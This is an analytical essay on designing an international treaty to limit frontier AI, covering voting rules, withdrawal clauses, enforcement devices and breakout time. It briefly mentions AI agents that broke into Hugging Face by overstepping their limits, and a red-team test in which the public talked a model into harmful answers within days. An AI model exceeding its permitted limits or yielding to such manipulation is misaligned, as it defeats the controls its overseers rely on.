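The team also found that effects measured at signing were larger than those measured at ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that the negotiations themselves, with their publicity and contacts between officials, may change behaviour more than the legal duties do. If so, conditional duties are at a disadvantage, because a promise made in 2027 would have its strongest effect that year, but Northland has to keep it in 2030.

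The evidence behind these results has a serious weakness because governments choose which treaties to join. Many of the 82 studies share this flaw, so combining them doesn't remove it. A treaty looks more effective than it is if the states that join were going to behave well anyway, and it looks harmful if repressive governments join to improve their image. Poirier and Hoffman offer the latter as a possible explanation for the results on children's rights. Political scientists have argued for years over how to correct for such choices. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) accepts that the problem is real but argues that a treaty can screen out unwilling states and still constrain the ones that join. Chilton and Posner raise another difficulty in *Treaties and Human Rights* (2018), arguing that some of the improvements researchers found after ratification may only reflect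 long-term trends.

People also tend to overstate what the study covered. *Lessons for COP30*, an article on environmental treaties, describes it as an analysis of 250,000 agreements, but that is the number of treaties in existence. An average over 53 treaties can also hide great successes, such as the Montreal Protocol, which the same article says eliminated 98% of ozone-depleting substances. Poirier and Hoffman themselves say that many treaties have either failed or received too little rigorous study to show a benefit.

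Two other limits of the study matter more for AI. It covered only treaties with more than two parties, so it left out the arms control treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, which a US-China agreement would most resemble. A treaty against a rare catastrophe such as nuclear war is also very hard to evaluate statistically, because no one can count the wars it prevented. The study is a good reason to distrust a treaty without penalties, but weak evidence that a small, enforceable agreement on AI would fail. It also found that smaller groups of states tended to do better.

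Domestic politics also affects whether a country's promise lasts. *The Breakdown of International Treaties* argues that treaties are most fragile when governments ratified them without a domestic fight, because nobody had to organise in their favour and so nobody is ready to defend them later. Its examples are the statute of the International Criminal Court and treaties protecting foreign investors. By this reasoning, a conditional halt is easy to sign because it requires nothing at first, and easy to abandon for the same reason. A standing duty would be harder to abandon, because auditing firms and inspectors would depend on it for income, and companies that had paid to comply would want newcomers to pay too.

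### Making it costly to leave

In the worked example, any penalty greater than 8 keeps a state that is certain to win in the agreement, even if nobody believes in the danger. States already use economic sanctions, and the World Trade Organization can authorise a member to retaliate against another that breaks its rules. It's harder to imagine effective sanctions against a leader in AI. The United States already restricts chip exports to China. The Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan could do the same to the United States only by cutting off a country they rely on for their defence.

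Southland could also respond by racing, as treaty law allows. But if the danger is real, racing would make Southland less safe too, so Northland may doubt that Southland would do it.

A deposit would avoid the need to organise sanctions afterwards. Each state might place $100 billion with a neutral bank and forfeit the money if it broke the agreement. Construction companies routinely post bonds that work this way, but for frontier AI it is only an idea. The sum would have to exceed what a government hoped to gain by winning, which might be trillions of dollars. States would also have to trust whoever held the money. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of its central bank's reserves, so China would probably be reluctant to leave a large deposit where they could freeze it.

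Other proposals would make it physically harder to break the agreement. Finke describes a scenario in which the parties jointly hold the keys to each other's AI infrastructure, so that any one of them can halt development by withholding its key. For example, the chips in a large data centre might run for thirty days and then need new codes from both governments. If Northland left, Southland would stop sending codes. If this reduced Northland's chance of winning from 100% to 50%, racing would again be worth only 1, and Northland would stay.

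Southland could restart the codes later, so this threat is easier to believe than a threat to destroy data centres. But a state could also withhold its key during a dispute about something else, such as tariffs, and shut down computers that hospitals and banks depend on. Shared keys are so far only a proposal, and they would not control chips without the lock, including any that a state had made for itself or hidden.

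*Treaty-Following AI*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes building the promise into AI systems. A state would deploy agents that generally obey its instructions but refuse to do anything that violates a particular treaty. If the treaty banned cyberattacks on power grids, an agent would refuse an official's order to carry one out. A treaty could also forbid agents from doing AI research at an uncontrollable speed, which Northland might badly want them to do in 2030. The agents would interpret the treaty under the ordinary rules of international law or under special rules, possibly with a tribunal to settle disputes. The paper also argues that states should be legally responsible for what these agents do.

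Governments might only need to know that their rivals' agents were of the right kind, without watching every instruction their rivals give, which would expose secrets. The paper also suggests that such agents might help enforce a leader's promise to share the later benefits of AI. If Southland could count on a share, it would lose less by coming second and have less reason to race.

The proposal covers only agents that states deploy, not those of private companies, which build the frontier models. Northland could also switch to an agent without the restriction, so its rivals would still have to inspect which agents it used. And nobody has shown that the agents would be reliable enough. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 overstepped much simpler limits than a treaty. The paper mentions Scale AI's Defense Llama, an existing model whose makers advertise that its training data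 included the laws of war, but training a model on a law does not ensure that it will refuse to break that law.

States would have to agree to a deposit, a shared key or a treaty-following agent before anyone was clearly ahead, because a leader would have little reason to accept one. They would probably agree only if they already feared the danger. Finke argues that such fear led states to agree on nuclear weapons. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of the Cuban Missile Crisis leading to nuclear war at one in three or higher, and in the same decade states agreed to a treaty that gave international inspectors unprecedented access. The parallel is imperfect, because that treaty requires inspections only of states without nuclear weapons. The five recognised nuclear powers, the leaders in this case, kept their bombs and admit inspectors voluntarily.

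## Who can block a decision inside the agreement

A state that is ahead in AI may not need to break an agreement if it can stop the other parties from tightening it. Suppose Northland, Southland and ten other states have a treaty that caps training runs at 10²⁵ FLOP. On 1 March 2028 they vote on lowering the cap to 10²⁴, because better algorithms have made smaller runs more dangerous. Eleven states vote yes and Northland votes no. Its leading company plans a run of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP from October 2028 to January 2029, which only the lower cap would forbid.

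Whether Northland has to stop the run depends on what rule, if any, the negotiators chose years earlier. If they chose none, the law of treaties lets Northland keep the old cap. Existing treaties use several other rules, some of which would bind Northland against its will.

### Unanimity

Under Article 5 of the Covenant of the League of Nations, the forerunner of the United Nations, most decisions required "the agreement of all the Members of the League represented at the meeting". In October 1931, after Japanese troops had moved into Manchuria, thirteen members of the League's Council voted to call on Japan to withdraw them by a fixed date. Japan voted against the resolution, so it had no legal force, and the troops stayed in Manchuria.

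Under the League of Nations Covenant, the votes of the states involved in some disputes did not count. The League's Assembly used that procedure in February 1933 to adopt a report against Japan by 42 votes to one. Japan announced the following month that it was leaving the League.

Unanimity protects strict rules as well as loose ones. If the treaty had started with a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, Northland could not have raised it without Southland's consent. Scher and colleagues defend consensus partly by arguing that it makes their agreement resistant to short-term pressure to relax the limits. But a fixed cap still gets looser in effect as algorithms improve, because developers can train more capable models with the same compute.

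### How the Montreal Protocol binds states that vote no

Article 2(9) of the *Montreal Protocol* lets the parties tighten their limits on chemicals that the protocol already controls. The secretariat must circulate a proposal for such an "adjustment" at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. The parties must first seek consensus, but if they fail, they can adopt the proposal "as a last resort" by a two-thirds majority vote. According to the University of Oregon's *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*, the decisions "shall be binding on all Parties" and normally take effect six months after the depositary (the UN official who keeps the treaty's records) sends them out.

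The parties used this procedure in December 1995 to tighten the limit on hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), gases that industry had adopted as a less harmful substitute for CFCs. Each industrialised country's limit depended partly on a percentage of its past CFC consumption. The parties cut that percentage from 3.1% to 2.8%, according to UNEP's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*. The change took effect on 5 August 1996, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996), without a vote in any parliament.

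Adding a chemical to the Montreal Protocol is much slower because it takes an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. In 2016 the parties agreed in Kigali to add hydrofluorocarbons, refrigerants that warm the climate, and phase them down. The US Senate did not approve the amendment until September 2022.

An AI treaty with the same rules would treat a lower cap on training compute as an adjustment, which Northland would have to obey. A limit on something the treaty had not covered, such as the compute that companies use to run finished models, would need an amendment, which Northland could decline to ratify. This is a serious gap, since developers increasingly improve their systems by letting models run for longer before they answer. Drafters could narrow it by listing several kinds of compute in the original treaty, even if they set no limits on some of them.

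The protocol's voting rule also shows how a large state can have a veto that isn't written into the treaty. Originally, the two-thirds majority had to include states responsible for at least half of all consumption. The parties later replaced this with separate majorities among developing countries and among the rest, according to the amendment published by UNEP. An AI treaty might similarly require one majority among states with frontier developers and another among all other states. If only the United States and China were in the frontier group, its majority would require both, so either could block every adjustment.

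The parties appear to have adopted all their adjustments by consensus, so it is hard to tell how well the power to outvote a state would work under strain. Governments also have to carry out decisions at home. In 2006 a US appeals court held that the parties' decisions on exemptions for methyl bromide, a pesticide, were not law that American courts could enforce. Congress had avoided this problem for the main timetable in 1990 by ordering the Environmental Protection Agency to speed up its own phase-out whenever the parties sped up theirs. Northland's parliament could pass a similar law when it ratifies the treaty, while it still supports the treaty's aims.

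### Silence as consent at the International Maritime Organization

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, used to wait for two thirds of the parties to accept each change to its conventions. Governments were so slow that none of the amendments they adopted to the 1960 convention on safety at sea ever entered into force. The agency's later conventions therefore use tacit acceptance, by which an amendment enters into force at a set time unless a specified number of parties object before then. The amendment then binds every party that did not object.

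Under Article 16 of MARPOL, the main convention on pollution from ships, two thirds of the parties present and voting can adopt an amendment to a technical annex. Parties then have at least ten months to object. If a third of them object, or if those objecting represent half the world's merchant tonnage, the amendment fails for everyone. Otherwise it enters into force six months later. A single party can exempt itself before the amendment enters into force by declaring that "its express approval will be necessary".

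In October 2022, Russia opted out of an IMO ban on heavy fuel oil in the Arctic. It wrote that the amendment would "not enter into force for the Russian Federation" on 1 November, PortNews reported. Russia wanted to use the fuel for at least five more years, according to High North News' *Russia and Canada Opt Out of Voluntary Heavy Fuel Oil Ban*. Canada supported the ban and intended to comply, but it sent a notice under the same treaty article because its own procedure for adopting the change might not be finished in time.

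The system handles routine changes well. In spring 2026, for example, the parties adopted stricter pollution limits for ships in the North-East Atlantic, which will enter into force on 1 September 2027, according to inforMARE's *The vote on the IMO's Net-Zero Framework is postponed again* (2026).

Tacit acceptance begins only after the parties adopt a rule, so opponents of a costly rule try to prevent its adoption. The Net-Zero Framework would charge ships for greenhouse gas emissions above a threshold. Governments approved the draft in April 2025 and met that October to adopt it. BIMCO's *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025) recounts that some states proposed requiring explicit acceptance of the framework, which MARPOL also allows. BIMCO, a shipping association, expected that change to delay the framework well beyond the planned date of late 2027 or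 stop it from taking effect.

The parties never voted on that proposal, because a Saudi motion to adjourn for a year passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions, according to CIMAC's *Extraordinary IMO MEPC meeting fails to adopt Net Zero Framework*. China voted to postpone, and Japan and South Korea, which had supported the framework in April, abstained. The Trump administration had threatened to retaliate against countries that backed it, according to National Law Review's *IMO Net-Zero Framework* (2026), and in March 2026 it asked the IMO to drop the framework. On 4 December 2026 governments postponed adoption again, until October 2027, according to Arab News' *UN maritime agency delays adopting plan to decarbonize ships*.

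The United States has no formal veto at the IMO, but it and its allies needed only a simple majority to delay the framework, while adopting it required two thirds. Northland could use the same tactic against a lower compute cap, especially if the other parties depended on it for chips or defence. Drafters could make this harder by requiring a vote on every proposal within, say, sixty days.

### Objection under the International Health Regulations

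The World Health Organization's International Health Regulations require states to detect and report disease outbreaks. The organisation's assembly can amend the regulations, and each state then has a fixed period to object. Under Article 61, an amendment that a state rejects in time "shall not enter into force with respect to that State". A group of objectors cannot stop an amendment for everyone else, as it can at the IMO.

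In June 2024 the assembly adopted amendments that included a new alert level called a "pandemic emergency". For most states the deadline for objections was 19 July 2025, ten months after the World Health Organization notified them. The United States rejected the amendments on 18 July. Its health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., and its secretary of state, Marco Rubio, argued that they gave the organisation too much influence over American health policy, which the organisation denied. The United States had already announced that it was leaving the organisation, but Kennedy and Rubio said the amendments would still have bound it if it had missed the deadline.

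The amendments took effect for most other countries that September. Under this rule a government has to act to avoid a new duty, so a distracted or divided government is bound by default. The American case suggests that a determined government can opt out without much trouble.

### What Northland would have to do

Suppose the treaty copies the time limits of these agreements, and the parties receive official notice of the new cap on the day of the vote, 1 March 2028.

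| Rule | How Northland can escape the lower cap | Deadline | If it does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | Vote no, which keeps the old cap for everyone | 1 March 2028 | The new cap binds it if the others agree |
| Ordinary amendment | Decline to ratify | None | It keeps the old cap |
| Montreal adjustment | Persuade four other states to vote no | 1 March 2028 | Bound from 1 September 2028 |
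| MARPOL tacit acceptance | Announce that its express approval is necessary | Before 1 July 2029 | Bound from 1 July 2029 |
| Health regulations | Reject the amendment | 1 January 2029 | Bound from 1 March 2029 |

Only the Montreal rule stops the planned run, because under it the new cap takes effect a month before training starts. Northland lost the vote, so it could lawfully escape the cap only by leaving the treaty. Under the shipping and health rules, the company finishes training before the new cap applies, so Northland doesn't need to object.

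Delay also weakens the cap. If algorithms improve threefold a year, then after the sixteen months that MARPOL allows, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP will achieve what 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP achieved on the day of the vote. An AI treaty would need to shorten the period from months to weeks. That is technically possible, because a developer can cancel a training run much faster than a shipowner can replace an engine. But governments would have less time to consult their parliaments, and some would probably object as a precaution, as Canada did to a rule it supported.

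Opting out also does more damage to a compute cap than to a ban on dirty fuel. The Arctic is still cleaner if Canada's ships eventually stop burning heavy oil and Russia's do not. If eleven states accept a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP while Northland trains at 10²⁵, they put themselves at a disadvantage to the state they were most worried about, and Northland may still build the dangerous model. The eleven could agree that the lower cap applies only if every state with a frontier developer accepts it, but that would restore Northland's veto. Individual opt-outs make more sense for duties such as reporting incidents, where eleven states can gain much without the twelfth.

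### Punishing a state that has a veto

Even if the lower cap binds Northland, somebody has to respond when it trains a larger model. Many treaties ultimately send serious breaches to the UN Security Council, which can order sanctions or authorise force. Under Article 27 of the UN Charter, such decisions need nine of fifteen votes, "including the concurring votes of the permanent members". China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can therefore each block action against themselves or a friend. (By long practice, abstaining doesn't count as a veto.)

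The United States and China, the two leading states in AI, are both permanent members of the UN Security Council and can veto its sanctions. The Council could therefore order sanctions against a country that let a small company break the cap, but not against the United States or China without that state's consent. A veto can also end monitoring. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel of experts that tracked breaches of the UN sanctions on North Korea, and the panel closed a month later. The sanctions remained because they had no expiry date and ending them would have required a new resolution.

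#### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, its representative Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority should own or control all dangerous nuclear activities, from uranium mines onwards. States that broke the rules would face swift punishment, and Baruch wanted to bar the permanent members of the Security Council from vetoing it. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements," he told the UN Atomic Energy Commission. Under his plan, the United States would give up its bombs once the system was working.

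The Soviet Union proposed the reverse order, in which states would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy existing stocks. It also wanted to keep the veto. Moscow had reason to fear majority votes, because most United Nations members were then friendly to Washington. The commission approved the American approach in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan then stalled in the Security Council, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

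The veto was probably not the only obstacle. The Soviet Union was already building a bomb and did not want foreign inspectors, and the United States would have kept its weapons during the transition. Dean Acheson, whose committee had written the proposal Baruch built on, thought abolishing the veto would achieve little. If a great power broke the agreement, punishing it could mean war, whatever the voting rule.

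China would face a version of the Soviet problem in an AI treaty with majority voting. It might expect American allies to outvote it on inspections and penalties, and it would be asked to accept this while behind in AI.

#### Snapback

In 2015 Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme in exchange for relief from UN sanctions. The Western powers worried that if Iran cheated, Russia or China would veto any attempt to restore the sanctions. Under paragraphs 11 and 12 of Security Council Resolution 2231, therefore, if a participant in the deal reported serious non-compliance, the sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Council voted to continue the relief. A permanent member could use its veto to end the relief but not to stop the sanctions from returning.

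France, Germany and the United Kingdom triggered this "snapback" on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before the clause was due to expire. On 19 September a resolution to continue the sanctions relief received only four of the nine votes it needed, so it failed without a veto. A week later Russia and China proposed a six-month delay, which also received four votes. The sanctions returned at the end of 27 September, New York time.

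Russia and China rejected the outcome. They argued that the Europeans had no right to trigger snapback because they had skipped the nuclear deal's dispute procedure and broken their own commitments under the deal. In October, Iran, Russia and China declared that Resolution 2231 had expired on schedule. A similar argument about the right to use snapback had worked against the United States in 2020, two years after it left the deal, when thirteen of the Council's fifteen members refused to recognise its attempt.

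The clause prevented a veto from blocking the formal return of sanctions, as its drafters intended. But it could not make Russia and China apply them, and sanctions on Iran lose much of their effect if China keeps buying its oil.

An AI treaty could use the same device by having members supply one another with chips for, say, a year at a time, with the supply ending unless the parties renewed it. Southland could then cut off Northland by refusing to renew. This would put pressure on a state that imports its chips but much less on one whose companies design them. As with shared keys, a rival could abuse this power, so the parties would probably want an independent body to confirm the facts before any cutoff.

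### What the AI drafts say

In Scher and colleagues' agreement, the United States and China, the first members of the Executive Council, can each block its decisions and veto those of the technical body. If the technical body's director-general lowers the cap in an emergency on 1 March 2028, the change lapses after thirty days unless both governments approve it. If Northland is one of those two governments, it can simply wait for the change to lapse. (The draft doesn't make clear whether it could also veto the change during the thirty days, or whether the director-general could issue the same change again on the thirty-first.)

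If Northland is outside the council, it has no vote and no right to object. Even amendments to the agreement take effect as soon as the council's members agree. The council must send proposals to the other parties with an explanation, and may invite some of them to its discussions, but it can ignore their recommendations. Scher and colleagues argue that requiring fewer signatures makes the agreement faster and more flexible, which is true as long as the United States and China cooperate.

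The consensus rule also covers inspections. If China suspected a hidden data centre in Nevada, it could ask for an inspection at short notice, but the council would have to approve it by consensus, so the United States could block it. The draft takes its inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention but reverses the voting rule. Under that convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the Executive Council vote to stop it within twelve hours. The chemical weapons rule seems clearly better, although no state has yet requested an inspection under it.

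A formal finding that the United States or China had broken the agreement would also need the accused state's vote. To avoid this, Scher and colleagues let any party take Protective Actions, such as sabotage or air strikes, on credible evidence and without a vote. The council reviews these actions afterwards, but it would be unlikely to condemn an American or Chinese strike if the state that carried it out had to agree. In practice, this removes the veto over punishment, as Baruch wanted, but each government judges the evidence for itself.

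*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* gives no state a veto over thresholds or inspections. Each of the fifteen council members has one vote, ten members must be present, and most decisions need a simple majority. For an emergency change to a threshold, the council seeks consensus for up to 24 hours and then votes. With ten members present and voting, six could lower a threshold over the objections of both the United States and China, so it's hard to imagine either government signing the treaty. But any party can block an amendment to the treaty's main text. If the council has recommended the amendment, a party can block it by rejecting it within 90 days.

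Finke describes how the parties would decide whether to loosen a limit. After five years, they would have to agree on the conditions for further development. If they could not, they might agree to extend the limit for two more years or end it. Because the agreement is meant to end after five years, a state that wants to race could apparently refuse every proposal and let the limit expire. Finke suggests that a chosen group of signatories could decide if unanimity seems out of reach. Drafters could also let the limit continue until the parties agree to change it, but then a state that benefits from the freeze could keep it in place indefinitely. The state that leads by then will probably want the limit to expire, and its rival will want it to continue.

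## Who can leave, how fast and on whose authority

A state that loses a vote on a compute cap can lawfully escape the cap by leaving the treaty. The withdrawal clause determines whether the state needs a reason and how long it has to wait. If the treaty has no such clause, the default rules in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties make leaving hard.

Under Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may leave a treaty as its terms provide, or at any time if all the other parties agree. Under Article 56, a state can't leave a treaty that has no exit clause unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. Even then, the state must give twelve months' notice.

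The drafters disagreed over which treaties a state could leave if the text had no exit clause. Helfer's *Terminating Treaties* (2012) describes a 1963 proposal to list them by Humphrey Waldock, a British lawyer working for the UN's International Law Commission. States could have left trade agreements and military alliances, but disarmament treaties would have continued indefinitely. The commission replaced his lists with the present, vaguer wording. A cap on frontier AI looks more like disarmament than trade, so a state would have a weak case for leaving one without an exit clause.

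In 1997, North Korea tried to leave the UN's covenant on civil and political rights. The UN's Human Rights Committee concluded that no state could leave the covenant, while the Secretary-General thought North Korea needed the consent of every other party. According to Helfer, a state that stops complying with a treaty after an invalid exit remains a party and may be in breach.

Article 62 lets a state withdraw after a fundamental change of circumstances. The change must remove an essential basis of the state's consent and radically transform its remaining duties, and the parties must not have foreseen it. Finke thinks a state outside an AI agreement could cause such a change by gaining a realistic chance of overtaking the members. But researchers have already described this possibility in detail, so negotiators could hardly claim later that nobody foresaw it. *Exiting Treaties* (Helfer, 2005)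 explains that international law construes such claims narrowly. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's attempt to use the rule to escape a 1977 treaty on Danube dams, even though communism had since collapsed.

### The "supreme interests" clause

Arms control treaties usually include an exit clause. In the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, Article X lets a party withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its "supreme interests". It must describe these events to the other parties and the Security Council three months in advance, but nobody has to agree with the description.

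The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty and New START, the 2010 treaty on American and Russian nuclear weapons, have nearly the same withdrawal clause, which requires a departing state to give its reasons (for New START's text, see "The World and Japan" Database, 2010). The Paris Agreement on climate change lets states leave without giving a reason, but they must wait longer (Huikuri, 2023).

| Treaty | When a state may give notice | Notice period | Must it give reasons? |
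|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Any time | 3 months | Yes |
| ABM Treaty | Any time | 6 months | Yes |
| New START | Any time | 3 months | Yes |
| Paris Agreement | After 3 years in force | 12 months | No |

North Korea gave notice on 12 March 1993 that it would withdraw from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It cited American and South Korean military exercises and a demand by the International Atomic Energy Agency for special inspections, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *UN Treaty on the Non Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2011). North Korea suspended the notice on 11 June, a day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. In January 2003 it ended the suspension and claimed that it needed to wait only one more day to complete its withdrawal.

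Article 68 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state revoke a notice of withdrawal before it takes effect, but has no rule for suspending a notice and resuming it ten years later. If that were allowed, a state could give notice that it was leaving an AI treaty, suspend the notice on the last day, and then leave at any time with a day's warning. Drafters could prevent this with a sentence requiring a state that suspends its notice to restart the full notice period if it later decides to leave.

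The American exit from the ABM Treaty was more orderly. On 13 December 2001 President George W. Bush gave Russia six months' notice, and the exit took effect on 13 June 2002. In the diplomatic note, reprinted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty*, the United States did not accuse Russia of anything and called relations with it cooperative. The extraordinary events it cited were that other states and groups were seeking weapons of mass destruction and that some states were developing long-range missiles. The United States left a treaty with one country because of what others were doing, and states might well leave an AI agreement for the same reason.

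These developments had built up over many years, so "extraordinary events" can apparently include a trend. A state leaving an AI treaty could cite three years of progress in a country that never joined.

When Russia's parliament approved the START II arms treaty in April 2000, the law listed American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty as an extraordinary event that would entitle Russia to leave START II, according to Russian Life's *U.S. Withdrawal from the ABM Treaty* (2000). This public and specific threat did not stop Bush from withdrawing. The day after the American exit took effect, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II.

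New START weakened even though neither party withdrew. In February 2023 Russia announced that it was suspending implementation, although the treaty's final articles provide for withdrawal but not suspension. Russia said it would keep to the warhead limits, but it stopped inspections and data exchanges. In September 2025 it proposed that both sides observe the limits for another year after the treaty ended. The United States did not respond, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. The parties had already used the one extension the treaty allowed.

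### When should a limit end?

A state may also want to end a limit because the danger has passed. In his July 2026 paper, Finke looked for precedents in eight cases: the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, the ABM Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, the Paris Agreement, and the Vienna and Montreal agreements on ozone, which he counts as one. None specifies what conditions in the world would end its restrictions. Their exit provisions mainly cover states that want to leave before the goal has been reached.

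In the survey, Finke wrongly gives the notice period in the Non-Proliferation Treaty as six months instead of three. He also writes that Japan gave notice under the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited the size and guns of warships, after 24 years. Japan actually gave notice on 29 December 1934, just over eleven years after the treaty entered into force in August 1923, according to UK Parliament's *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1922). The treaty ended on 31 December 1936, the earliest date its text allowed.

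The second mistake slightly affects his argument. He would leave out a withdrawal clause if no outside state could develop frontier AI, partly because of the naval treaty's "relative success". But that treaty let any party end it on two years' notice after an initial period, and Japan did so at practically the first opportunity.

Finke calls a condition that loosens or ends a limit a relaxation condition, and judges each candidate by four criteria. Accuracy is how well it tracks whether the danger has really fallen, even when companies try to game it. Verifiability is whether all parties can tell that it has been met. Preservation of sovereignty is how much room a state keeps to change its mind, and precedent is whether something similar has worked before. He ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. These are his grades:

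| Condition for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| No accidents involving AI | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A joint worldwide project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| None | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| A fixed end date | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
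| A condition specified later | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium |

The grades are one researcher's judgement, and the paper's text rates the precedent for having no condition as low, not medium. The reasons behind the grades are more useful. For example, a date is easy to check, but developers who expect the limit to expire can spend the last year preparing to develop AI rapidly once it does.

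A period without accidents is only weak evidence of safety, because the models in use during the limit are less capable than those that would follow. Someone could also cause an incident on purpose to keep the limit in place. The parties could instead keep the limit until they have set up a joint development project, but any state whose participation was essential could then prolong the limit by staying out.

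Only preparedness, meaning safety research and society's ability to cope, gets a high grade for accuracy, but nobody has a good way to measure it. A council of experts could estimate the chance of catastrophe over, say, 25 years, but governments might reject its estimate. The council could instead publish a list of research problems and lift the limit once somebody had solved them.

A third option is a practical test, such as whether people can talk a model into producing harmful output. Finke describes an experiment in which testers spent 3,000 hours trying, and none of them got harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. If passing the first test had been a condition for relaxing the limit, the parties would have lifted it too early.

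This is why he would leave the conditions to a new organisation. The conditions would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. The limit lasts five years, or seven if the parties extend it. During that time, any state can leave by citing extraordinary events and giving notice, so the limit binds an unwilling state for only four months after it gives notice.

### Why four months?

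Finke considers a state outside the agreement that was far behind but has now acquired enough chips for a training run at the limit and is starting to build a data centre for them. He thinks the members should be able to leave in time to stay ahead. In data from Epoch AI, the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, and the fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale one would take twelve. He chose the shorter figure as the notice period. Roughly seven in ten of the 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau analysed in *Exit, No Exit* (2010) have a longer one.

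Suppose the outsider starts building on 1 January 2030 and a member gives notice the same day. Both can start training at the beginning of May. But if satellites reveal the site only in March, the member is bound until July and the outsider gets a two-month head start. Finke accepts that faster construction would also give the outsider a head start.

He chose the period to suit the state that leaves. The states that stay need to know how much warning they would get, which depends on the speed of training. Take Northland, which in 2030 is ahead and has 200,000 chips comparable to Nvidia's H100. Each can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision normally used for training. (Scher and colleagues' figure is twice as high because it assumes lower precision.) If Northland gets 40% of this in practice, its chips manage

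200,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second.

A run of 10²⁶ FLOP then takes about two weeks, and one of 10²⁷ FLOP takes nearly five months. If Northland gives notice on 1 January and keeps to the cap until 1 May, it finishes the smaller run in mid-May and the larger one in late September. The other parties have four and a half months from the notice before the first model exists, and almost nine before the second.

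They could use that time to bargain, cut off chip exports or prepare runs of their own. If the treaty has only two parties, Northland's exit ends it for both. A larger treaty stays in force for the rest, as Helfer explains, and a lawful exit isn't a breach that would release them. So Southland also has to give notice before it can train. If it first spends January and February trying to change Northland's mind, it will be free to train two months after Northland. Every member therefore has a reason to give notice as soon as the first one does, and the treaty could collapse within days. Drafters could reduce this pressure by letting any other party leave on the same date as the first, however late it decides.

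Northland can also prepare during the notice period by buying chips, collecting data and testing its code on small runs. The United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty on 2 August 2019 after six months' notice, and sixteen days later it tested a missile that the treaty had prohibited.

All this assumes that Northland obeys the cap until its notice runs out. If it secretly starts training on 1 January, it would have a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP by mid-January. By 1 May its chips could have done about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than Epoch AI estimates was used to train Grok 4. *Exiting Custom* (Helfer, 2010) notes that a state remains legally responsible after leaving a treaty for breaches it committed beforehand, but the other states would still face a finished model. They get four months' warning only if inspectors can see what Northland's chips are doing throughout the notice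 period.

### Breakout time

An agreement can also give the parties more warning by setting its limits further from the danger. The 2015 Iran nuclear deal aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb, an interval known as breakout time. A proposal from September 2026 applies this idea to AI. It would cap model capability and chip stocks low enough that a skilled and well-funded team would still need two to three years to develop gravely dangerous AI, meaning a model that can improve itself without human help or enable an attack with biological weapons. If somebody leaked a more efficient training method, the parties would lower the limits.

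A treaty could permit a stronger model without shortening the time to breakout if it allowed fewer chips. The proposal's target is as much as three years because any estimate will be rough, and an estimated three years might turn out to be one.

The Iran deal suggests that such a margin is worth having. The United States left in May 2018, and Iran didn't exceed the limit on its stock of enriched uranium until July 2019. By early 2023, American officials estimated that Iran could produce enough material for one bomb in about twelve days. The margin gave diplomats several years to try, unsuccessfully, to repair the deal.

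It would be much harder to maintain for AI. Inspectors can weigh uranium, but nobody has a comparable way to measure how far today's models are from a dangerous one. By the proposal's estimates, in September 2026 developers were one to two years from fully automated AI research, and models with published weights were six to eight months behind the best. Deleting every unpublished frontier model would therefore add only six to eight months, leaving developers 18 to 32 months from fully automated research. To be confident of more than two years, the parties would also have to take chips away from companies that already own them, which would be a major concession for the country with most of the chips.

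### Who decides at home?

International law governs whether a state's notice of withdrawal is valid, but domestic law determines who may give it. The US Constitution requires two thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty, but has no rule about leaving one. In December 1978 President Jimmy Carter gave notice, without asking the Senate, that the US was ending its defence treaty with Taiwan. Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued. In *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979), the Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed without deciding whether Carter had the power to end the treaty alone. Four justices thought the matter was for politicians to settle, and a fifth thought the case was premature because Congress had not yet confronted the president. Presidents have since treated withdrawal as their decision. When 32 members of the House of Representatives sued over withdrawal from the ABM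 Treaty in 2002, a federal court dismissed that case too.

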